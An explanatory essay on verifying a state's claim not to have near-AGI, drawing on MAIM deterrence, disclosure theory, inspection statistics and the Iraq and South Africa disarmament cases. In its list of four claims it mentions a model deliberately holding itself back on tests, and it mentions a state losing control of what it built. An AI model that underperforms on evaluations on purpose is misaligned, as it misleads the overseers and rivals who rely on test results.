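# Proving to a suspicious rival that a state does not have a near-AGI capability

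## What would a state have to prove, and why would it want to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and each government worries about what would follow if the other side got there first. A state in that position may one day want to tell its rival that it does not have AGI and is not close to having it. The state making this negative claim is the prover, and the rival deciding whether to believe it is the verifier. The prover denies having the threshold capability, which is AGI or its immediate precursor, the level of ability that the verifier would treat as an intolerable shift in power. Experts dispute where that level lies, and nobody can judge a negative claim until both states share a working definition, so we assume here that they have agreed on one.

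The verifier is a rival state with its own AI program and spies, and it may attack if it decides that the claim is false.

### The fear of a lasting lead

A lead in most technologies wears off as others copy it. AGI might be different, because AI research is itself intellectual work, and a state with AGI could set it to building better AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a single AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Suppose this whole workforce speeds up progress only tenfold. It would still fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a state that ran it for six months before its rival could start would gain five years of progress at the old pace. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr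 Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.)

They distinguish two degrees of military advantage a state might gain. It might gain weapons that let it subdue rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", which would also neutralize the deterrent, for instance by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation. In that case, they write, the first mover's advantage could last for years or indefinitely. A rival may also fear that the leading state might lose control of what it built, because the damage would not stop at that state's borders.

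Much of this is conjecture. Nobody knows how much automated research would speed up AI progress, or whether it would yield weapons of this kind. But states act on their fears, whether or not those fears later prove sound, and automated AI research has come closer since 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. IFP, a Washington policy institute, takes their letter to mean that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

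### Sabotage as the expected reply

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a rival would turn to preventive sabotage, a cyber or physical attack meant to stop the project before it reaches the threshold. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

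The attacks they have in mind escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The victim might not notice, because training runs are hard to predict even without interference. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, then missiles, then wider hostilities. Defense looks poor at every step. For example, they estimate that burying a datacenter would make construction take three to five times as long, and it would do nothing against insiders and hackers.

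Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not do so, which is a reason to doubt MAIM's assumption that sabotage would reliably follow. But a state trying to prove it lacks a near-AGI capability cannot count on its rival to show the same restraint.

### The trouble with watching a rival

MAIM requires a state to know how far a rival's research project has come, and to know it in time to act, whereas MAD requires a state to know that it has been attacked. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an August 2025 guest commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, accepts much of the logic of MAIM but doubts that either the United States or China can observe the other's progress well enough to make it work.

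Relying on spies to track a rival's progress may have several problems. Spies can count chips and datacenters most easily, but these may be poor guides to progress if it comes from new algorithms, new model designs or better use of data. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for any agency to report on. The work is spread across many laboratories, with at least a dozen in the United States alone, according to the commentary. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent in a position to measure a rival's progress is also in a position to steal the rival's work.

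A state that knows too little about a rival's AI program can make two errors. It can attack a harmless program. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, infer a dash for superintelligence and set off a sabotage plan, when the chips were for a national cloud-computing service. It can also miss a dangerous program, perhaps because its spies never hear of a powerful new model design, and find out only when it can no longer match its rival. Better information is the only way to reduce both errors. Being slower to attack makes the first rarer but the second more common, and being quicker does the opposite.

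Even a small suspicion might be enough to provoke an attack. Let *p* be the verifier's estimate of the probability that the prover is near the threshold. Let *L* be the loss the verifier expects if it leaves a real project alone, and *C* the harm it expects from retaliation and escalation if it attacks. If the attack would work, attacking is better than waiting whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. A verifier that thought a rival's dominance twenty times worse than the fallout from an attack would strike at any suspicion above 5 percent. Between nuclear powers *C* is very large, so the true figure may be a good deal higher. The prover therefore has to bring *p* below *C*/*L* rather than to zero, and *C*/*L* falls as the verifier's fear of losing grows.

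According to the commentary, this can reinforce itself. Each side expects the other to attack if it believes AGI is near, concludes that it should attack first, and knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

### Why deny having it

A state that is nowhere near AGI therefore has a motive to prove it, because it could be attacked over a capability it does not have. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that rumors alone could make rivals fear such a capability. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections of one another, so that nobody has to rely on espionage alone. They also think verification could help protect bystanders, since a state that can tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter serving ordinary customers has less reason to attack both.

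A state that *is* close may have the same wish. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, remarked in 1960 that a nation near a decisive weapon may want to forswear it, if it can. Doing so is difficult because renouncing the weapon protects a state only if its rival believes the renunciation, and the rival knows that a state racing for the weapon would say the same thing. The AI Frontiers commentary makes this point about China, which would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress, both to avoid sabotage and to win. A denial therefore carries almost no weight without evidence that a state with something to hide could not easily supply.

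Supplying the evidence is risky. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory has no secret breakthrough may also learn its ordinary trade secrets, and a rival could use a map of a country's datacenters to choose targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only a verdict, though they call the idea speculative.

### How developers make a frontier model

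The evidence a state would have to provide depends on how developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day. They need chips, algorithms and data. The chips are specialized processors, which developers install by the tens of thousands in datacenters. Compute is the amount of calculation the chips perform, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure by which it learns. The data is what it learns from, mostly text and computer code, along with problems whose answers a program can check.

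During training, the chips process the data for weeks or months while the learning procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves. Further rounds of training then make the model better at following instructions, reasoning and carrying out long tasks. The finished model is a file of weights that fits on a few ordinary storage drives, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Chips remain just as important after training, because with more of them the owner can run more copies at once or let the model work longer on a hard problem.

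An outsider can see a state's computing power far more easily than its algorithms. Datacenters are large and use a great deal of electricity, and their chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose that states track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. They report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. But a new algorithm may take up only a few pages, or exist only in the heads of a small team. The correlation also describes models built with the methods of their time, so it cannot rule out a better method that nobody has published. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that it had trained cheaply.

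### Four claims in one

The prover would give the verifier a declaration, a formal list of its relevant sites, chips, training runs and models. Inspectors could visit a listed datacenter and compare it with its description, but they could not learn there whether the declaration is complete. Every line could be accurate while the state runs a covert project in a building it left off the list.

Hidden buildings are only one way for the claim to be false. A negative claim about AGI is really four claims:

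- The prover has no hidden computers on which it could train or run a system at the threshold.
- It has no hidden research advance that would let a given number of chips achieve more than the verifier thinks possible.
- Its models have no untested ability, nothing that the tests missed and that better prompting, added tools, some further training or more computing time would bring out.
- It has shown no deliberately weak result, whether the developer held the model back or the model held itself back.

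All four must be true at once, whereas a state could show that it *had* AGI with a single demonstration. They also depend on one another. The number of hidden chips the verifier can safely overlook depends on how good the prover's secret methods might be, because a better method needs fewer chips. Thorough tests of a declared model don't help with an undeclared one. Low scores are evidence of low ability only if the verifier has some reason to think the system was performing as well as it could.

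### US-China contact in December 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced so far would let either check the other's claim to lack a near-AGI capability. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, around President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

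US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that the sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both aims are relevant to a state's claim that it lacks a capability, since states that understand each other's tests will find it easier to argue about the results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

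Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That is a promise about conduct, and Bessent described no means of verifying it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in datacenters abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts the leaders' next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

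Researchers have gone further than the governments. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together on AI risk, published a paper by twelve authors from both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad governance goals into claims that can be checked, using three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. The paper also deals with shared safety commitments, where the parties have at least said what they will do, whereas a state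 that denies being close to AGI is asking its rival to accept a claim that also covers projects it has not shown.

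## Why is absence harder to show than presence?

A state with AGI could prove it with a single demonstration, but no demonstration would prove that a state lacks AGI. The state can let its rival's experts test a system on hard problems they choose, but if the system fails, they learn only that it couldn't solve those problems that day, and nothing about any other system the state may have.

A state that denies having AGI is claiming that no site, team or model in the country has reached the threshold, including those the verifier has never heard of. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They point out that a state can easily open the facilities and people it has declared. It can credibly show what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing something else. A law against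 building AGI would also be weak evidence, even with a record of prosecutions, because the government could be secretly breaking it.

### Narrowing the claim

Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope with this, none of them complete. Inspectors start from declarations, because a declaration replaces a sweeping denial with a limited number of concrete statements they can check. A declaration also makes cheating easier to recognize. Even with good data on a chip's activity, an outsider often can't tell what kind of work it is doing, but a chip in an undeclared building is a violation whatever it is doing.

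Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies. For example, if a state declares three datacenters but its power company supplies five, the state would have to explain the difference. These searches are useful even when they find nothing, because a state that expects them is less likely to cheat.

The remaining method is to count something that every project needs and that exists in a known, limited quantity, such as computing power. If a country owned a million AI chips and inspectors had accounted for 900,000 of them, they would know that any hidden project had at most 100,000, even if they never found it. Harack and his co-authors concede that secret chip production would make the count wrong. They add that money and skilled people are limited too, so a country that puts more of both into its known factories has less left for secret ones.

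Inspectors cannot rule out hidden ideas by counting, because a country has no fixed stock of research advances from which they could subtract the published ones, and there is no fixed number of ways to prompt a model.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

The philosopher Steven Hales argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005) that negatives can be proved, despite the common saying that they can't. Any claim is equivalent to the denial of its opposite, so if negatives could not be proved, nothing could. Hales gives the example of unicorns. If unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them; it contains none; therefore unicorns never existed. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the premises.

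Hales thinks that nothing people conclude from experience is certain, whether positive or negative. A search for Bigfoot cannot prove with certainty that the animal doesn't exist, since a believer can always reply that it is hiding in the next stand of trees. Likewise, the positive claim that all swans are white looked safe until someone found black ones in Australia.

Hales is right about the logic, and no evidence could satisfy a verifier who demanded certainty. But the unicorn argument assumes that unicorns would have left fossils, and animals do not try to avoid leaving fossils. The prover's version assumes that a covert project would have left traces and that the verifier would have found them, but a state with such a project would employ people to prevent traces from being left or found.

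Harack and his co-authors mention a firmer method, proof by exhaustion, which means checking every possible case. A visitor can prove that there is no elephant in a house by looking in every room, but only if the visitor knows about all the rooms. Much of what a verifier knows about where to look comes from the prover. Exhaustion might come close to proof for very large datacenters, which are few and hard to hide, but it won't for research ideas. For most of the negative claim, the verifier can at best establish a low probability that the claim is false.

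### Why a poor showing proves little

The prover also chooses much of what the verifier sees. In disclosure theory, economists study what a listener should infer when an interested party can withhold evidence but not forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the founding models in 1981, and Barton Lipman explains their reasoning in *Hotelling Lectures* (2023).

Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove the quality of his own. If all stayed silent, buyers would pay for the average, 5.5, so the seller with a 10 would do better by proving it. The silent sellers would then average only 5, so the seller with a 9 would prove his quality too, and so on until only the seller with a 1 had nothing to gain. Buyers can therefore treat silence as an admission of low quality. Economists call this unraveling, and it leads sellers to reveal their quality without being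 forced to.

A listener can infer bad news from silence only if people with good news can prove it. Lipman gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays by playing. Someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist can also choose not to play. So the listener can tell the two apart when both want to pass for pianists, but not when both want to pass for people who can't play, since then neither will play.

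A state that fears sabotage wants its rival to believe it is far from AGI. Suppose a strong state is close to AGI and a weak one is not. The weak state can show low test scores, modest datacenters and frustrated researchers, but the strong state can show all of these too, by presenting its older models and lesser sites. The strong state could also show a success, but it has every reason not to. A verifier that put the chance of facing a strong state at 20 percent before the presentation should therefore still put it at 20 percent afterwards. The same problem arises with degrees of ability. Lipman remarks that someone with $20 can prove that he has at least $10 by showing it, but can never prove that he has no more hidden.

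The verifier also can't get the prover to reveal the truth by being skeptical. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves unproved, which pushes honest sellers to prove more. A verifier that assumed the worst would conclude from every poor showing that the prover had AGI, and a state without AGI would have no way to show otherwise. Real states can also forge evidence, which the sellers in these models can't, so they are harder to believe.

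The weak state therefore needs evidence that a strong one would struggle to copy, and how hard evidence is to copy depends partly on who selects it. Lipman describes a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller has time to show only one feature of her product. If she may pick any good feature, the buyer learns only that the product has at least one. If she must show the first good feature on an agreed list, and she shows the fourth, the buyer also learns that the first three are bad. Similarly, an inspector learns little from a datacenter that the prover recommends, but more from one he picks himself at short notice, because a strong state cannot count on having already removed the evidence there.

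### What a refusal means

Nobody has a check that works for a whole country and reveals only whether a claim is true. If one existed, the verifier might treat a refusal to undergo it as a confession. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay on an internet forum, takes this view, arguing that no legitimate reason to refuse would remain. This would be another case of unraveling, and it would greatly help honest states. But an honest state may have good reasons to refuse the checks that exist now. It may want to protect trade secrets or the locations of military computers, or, as Harack and his co-authors suggest, it may have been bluffing about its strength to someone else.

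A 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, which Lipman also presents, allows for honest parties who cannot produce proof. The same logic applies to states. Suppose the verifier starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a state is strong, and no strong state could pass the check. If every weak state could accept the check, a refusal would prove that the state was strong. If nine weak states in ten could accept it, a refusal would raise suspicion to 71 percent. If only half could, suspicion would rise to 33 percent. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence when the check is less intrusive, which gives honest states a reason to want such checks.

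The verifier might also hope to draw out evidence by announcing in advance how it will respond, for example by promising to leave alone any state that opens a certain list of sites. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) compared a judge who commits to a reward policy beforehand with one who decides after seeing the evidence, and found that both reach the same outcome under conditions they consider natural. Their result may not carry over exactly, because it assumes a reward that can vary by degrees, whereas a missile strike either happens or doesn't. Still, it gives little reason to think that such a promise could replace missing evidence.

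### What a clean search is worth

A search that the verifier controls can separate the strong state from the weak one, because the strong state runs a risk that the weak one does not. How much a clean result should reassure the verifier depends on two numbers. One is *p*, its suspicion beforehand. The other is the search's detection power, *d*, the probability that it would find a violation if there were one. If the search never raises a false alarm, the suspicion that remains after it finds nothing is

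*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Counts make the formula easier to follow. If 1,000 situations look alike to the verifier and its suspicion is 20 percent, the rival has a covert project in 200 of them and no project in the other 800. A search with a detection power of 80 percent finds 160 of the projects and misses 40. It also finds nothing in the 800 cases without one. Of the 840 searches that find nothing, 40 have missed a project, which is 4.8 percent.

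| Suspicion before the search | After a clean search, *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 95% | *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

Suspicion is hard to reduce to a low level. Lowering it from 20 percent to 1 percent requires a search with about a 96 percent chance of detecting a project if one exists. Such a search would miss only one project in 25, whereas the search above missed one in five.

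Detection power, *d*, has to cover the whole country and assume that the prover is trying to hide a project. Suppose inspectors would certainly find a violation at any declared site, but the verifier thinks any covert project has a 70 percent chance of being somewhere else. Then *d* is only 30 percent, and a flawless inspection that finds nothing lowers suspicion only from 20 percent to 15. If the verifier is unsure how good its search is, and thinks *d* is equally likely to be 95 percent or 50 percent, it should use the average, 72.5 percent, which leaves a suspicion of 6.4 percent. The prover can therefore reassure the verifier by helping it test the search, for instance by letting it search for objects that a third party has hidden.

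Real searches raise false alarms, which endanger an honest prover. Suppose that the rival's starting suspicion is 20 percent, and that a search with a detection power of 80 percent also flags one innocent state in ten. A clean result then lowers suspicion to 5.3 percent, compared with 4.8 percent if there were no false alarms. False alarms matter more when the search flags a state. An alarm raises suspicion to 67 percent, which means that one alarm in three is false. If the starting suspicion is 5 percent, seven alarms in ten are false. A more sensitive search that flags more innocent activity could make war by mistake more likely, unless the two sides have agreed on how to clear up an alarm before anyone acts on it.

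The verifier has to choose the initial suspicion that goes into the formula. After the same clean search, with *d* at 80 percent, an analyst who began with a suspicion of 5 percent ends at 1 percent, while a colleague who began at 50 percent ends at nearly 17. There may be no way to show that either starting point was wrong. In *War and Chance*, Friedman observes that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that experts have a poor record of anticipating major international events. Moderate evidence leaves such disagreements largely in place, so narrowing them takes strong evidence.

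### How much doubt can a rival live with?

Under the simple rule from earlier, the verifier attacks if its suspicion exceeds *C*/*L*. With a cost *C* of 5 and a loss *L* of 100, measured in the same unit, it tolerates a suspicion of up to 5 percent, so the search that lowered suspicion from 20 percent to 4.8 percent is just good enough. If the verifier instead fears permanent domination and puts the loss at 1,000, it tolerates only 0.5 percent, and the search would need a detection power of about 98 percent, even though the prover is no closer to AGI.

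*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012), which models how a new military technology leads to war, gives some guidance on when the feared loss will be large. In the model, when one side already has the technology, war is more likely if its spread would probably cause a large and lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, as with AGI, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it. So the leading state has the most need to convince its rival that it lacks a near-AGI capability, and its rival probably also has the most reason to doubt it.

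An attack is a yes-or-no decision, which also affects the prover's incentives. Lipman shows that when a listener can only accept or reject, and already leans toward accepting, there is a stable outcome in which nobody proves anything. A prover whose rival's suspicion is well below *C*/*L* can therefore keep its secrets. Evidence helps when it would lower suspicion from above that threshold to below it, but the prover has to guess where the threshold is.

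Governments decide how much doubt to accept by political judgment, not calculation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the negotiations in early 1963 for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

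Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects the same quarrel over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubt, and opponents of a deal use that doubt to demand more intrusive access. He concludes, "We will not prove the negative," and would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond. That seems right for an agreement that limits training runs. A state trying to talk its rival out of an attack needs to come closer to proving the negative, though it too can stop at *C*/*L*.

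The rule also assumes that an attack would work. If it works only with probability *s*, and the verifier bears *C* either way, the verifier should attack only if *p* exceeds *C*/(*s* × *L*). With *C* = 5, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, the tolerable suspicion doubles from 5 to 10 percent. An attack might also backfire if the prover rebuilds somewhere the verifier cannot find.

An attacker, however, loses far less from covert sabotage that the victim may never notice than from a missile strike. If that loss is 0.5 and the odds of success are still even, the tolerable suspicion falls to 1 percent. Evidence that is good enough to prevent an air raid may therefore not be good enough to prevent the hacking of a training run.

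### What the verifier gains by waiting

In practice, the verifier can also wait and look again, instead of attacking now or never attacking. Suppose waiting one period would reveal the truth, but a real project has a probability *h* of crossing the threshold in the meantime. If the verifier waits, it suffers the loss *L* with probability *p* × *h*, and with probability *p* × (1 − *h*) it discovers a project that it can still stop, losing *C* by attacking. Waiting is better if *p* is below *C* / [*h* × *L* + (1 − *h*) × *C*].

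With a cost of 5, a loss of 100, and a 10 percent chance that a real project succeeds during the wait, the verifier should hold off attacking until its suspicion reaches 34 percent, rather than 5 percent. That threshold falls to 9.5 percent if the chance of success is 50 percent, and to about 5.5 percent if the chance is 90 percent. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when progress is slow. Automated AI research would weaken it, since a rival could make more progress between inspections. If the verifier expects to learn nothing by waiting, it has no reason to wait unless the attack would become easier.

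Political scientists have studied the same choice in the case of nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modeled a state that can invest in military power and a rival that may not see it do so. When the rival sees every investment, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. When the rival can miss investments, the state may be tempted to invest secretly and present it with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so it may attack a state that has hidden nothing.

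*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time to the problem. One state works toward a nuclear weapon while another watches. The program has two stages, and in each period it has a fixed chance of completing the current one. The watcher occasionally gets accurate news of the program's progress and otherwise hears nothing. If it is willing to fight over an advanced program but not an early one, it attacks when it learns that the program has completed the first stage, or when it has gone too long without news.

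In this model, the watcher can grow more suspicious the longer it hears nothing. Suppose a program has a 30 percent chance per period of clearing the first hurdle and a 10 percent chance of clearing the second. By Bas and Coe's formula, the watcher's suspicion that the program has reached the second hurdle is 77 percent after five periods without news and 94 percent after ten. If the chance of clearing the second hurdle is instead 50 percent per period, suspicion never rises above 43 percent, because a program that had reached that hurdle would probably have finished by now and the watcher would have seen the bomb test.

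Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when the weapon is ready, but AGI may have no equivalent of a bomb test, and a state could finish a system in secret. The lack of an announcement would then not reassure a rival. With the same 30 percent chance of clearing the first hurdle in each period, the verifier's estimate of the chance that the program had cleared it would rise to 83 percent after five periods without news and 97 percent after ten, however hard the second hurdle was.

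Some wars in this model are mistaken, because the watcher attacks a real program that is still at the first hurdle, thinking it is further along. American and Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, so a verifier on either side would face the same uncertainty about how far the other has come. In Bas and Coe's simulations, more frequent news makes the watcher more patient and mistaken wars rarer. It doesn't always make the weapon less likely, because a more patient watcher also gives the program more time.

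The two states could instead agree that the program will stop. Bas and Coe find that such a deal holds only if the watcher would fight over a violation and the expected penalty for cheating outweighs the temptation. For a program already at the second hurdle, this requires [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *D* to be at least *λ* × *G*. Here *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the watcher notices the attempt, *D* is the combined losses from the war that the deal avoids, and *G* is what the cheater would gain from the weapon. If *τ* is 60 percent and *λ* is 10 percent, the deal holds if the gain is no more than 6.4 times the losses. If *λ* rises to 50 percent, the limit falls to 1.6 times. Fast progress thus weakens both a promise to stop short of AGI and the case for waiting.

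When a watcher learns that a program is still at the first hurdle, its suspicion falls back to zero and then starts to rise again. Evidence that a state is not near AGI goes out of date in the same way. If a rival thought the state had a 2 percent chance each month of secretly coming within reach of AGI, its suspicion would pass 5 percent within three months of receiving even perfect proof.

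## What happened when states tried to prove they had no weapon?

Iraq and South Africa both secretly got rid of their most feared weapons around 1991, then had to persuade outsiders that they were hiding nothing. South Africa succeeded in about three years, but Iraq was still trying when the United States invaded in 2003.

### Iraq destroys the weapons and the proof

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons program, and said sanctions would stay until it complied. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected most of these programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspected the nuclear one. Iraq declared some of its weapons to the inspectors, but that summer it secretly destroyed others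 without keeping records that could later show how much it had destroyed.

Iraq also had a history of cheating. It had hidden the extent of its nuclear program before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that program and most of its biological weapons program. Inspectors uncovered the concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). In August 1995 Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar notice. UNSCOM left in December 1998, when four days of bombing began, and never returned.

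Inspectors from a successor body returned to Iraq in November 2002, under threat of war, and Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council in January that most of it reprinted earlier documents and that it settled few open questions. For example, Iraq said it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix warned against concluding that the agent still existed, but could not rule it out.

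In early March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The invasion began two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the group concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq's denial was therefore true in 2003, but a rival could have learned little from it about what Iraq might do a few years later.

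### Why finding nothing did not help

American analysts had come to assume that Iraq deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Its author thinks that the inspectors' persistence had largely disarmed Iraq, but that nobody outside the country was convinced. Coe and Vaynman point out that in 2002 the US intelligence community's belief that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at concealment, so the analysts did not expect direct evidence and were not troubled by its absence.

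In the updating formula, they gave inspections a very low detection power. An analyst who was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who gave inspectors a 10 percent chance of finding them, would still be 89 percent sure after they found nothing. The reasoning from those numbers is valid, but the numbers were wrong. They seemed sensible because Iraq had been deceptive in the past.

Cooperating with inspectors did little to reassure skeptics either. As the inspectors arrived, Pollack (2002), in *Escaping the Inspections Trap*, predicted that Saddam would probably cooperate without disarming. Anyone who believed this would expect the same behavior from a guilty Iraq as from an innocent one. Before the war, the Washington Institute, a think tank, worried that if inspectors found little and declared the dismantling finished, governments might lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq.

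### Why Iraq did not do more

Iraq had little to gain from telling the truth. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that revealing more about its past programs would have made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but that continued denial would also have kept them in place. Saddam's government also had trouble controlling its own officials, and an order to cooperate is less likely to work when the people who receive it have their own reasons to keep quiet. An article in The Foreign Service Journal reports that Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, told its author that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and Iraq chose to do without the inspectors.

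Saddam also had reason to fear the inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman draw here on political scientist Gregory Koblentz's work on how the regime's concern for its survival shaped its dealings with inspectors. At the time, the United States was covertly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

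A popular older explanation is that Saddam kept up the ambiguity to deter Iran. Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it. Whatever the motive, senior American officials saw Iraq turn inspectors away from its most sensitive buildings, and most of them concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Debs and Monteiro thought that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors, free to watch every possible site all the time, would have satisfied Washington at far less cost than a war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. But the group did this after an invasion had removed the government, so its success shows that such a search was technically possible and is little evidence of whether Saddam could have survived one.

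Their argument also assumes that the United States invaded because it feared the weapons. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, finds scholars divided on this. Some think the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the country from Iraqi weapons and Iraq's links to terrorists, while others think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, better proof might have changed the timing of the war or the support for it without preventing it, because proof can only prevent an attack that depends on the rival's suspicion.

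### South Africa's fifteen years of paperwork

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, took them apart, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991. It melted the bomb uranium into ingots and included them in the list of all its nuclear material that it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It did not say that the uranium had come from bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. The head of its Atomic Energy Corporation later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

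The IAEA's member states asked its director to verify that the list was complete, which meant working out how much enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves a large amount of depleted uranium. Enrichment doesn't create or destroy atoms, so the uranium-235 that went in must equal the total in the product, the depleted uranium and the plant's pipes. If South Africa had hidden some of its product, the inspectors would have found less uranium-235 than had gone in.

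*South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes how the inspection team examined the history of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The team wanted more, and also got the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980 and records of imported material. States have to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked samples of the records and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen.

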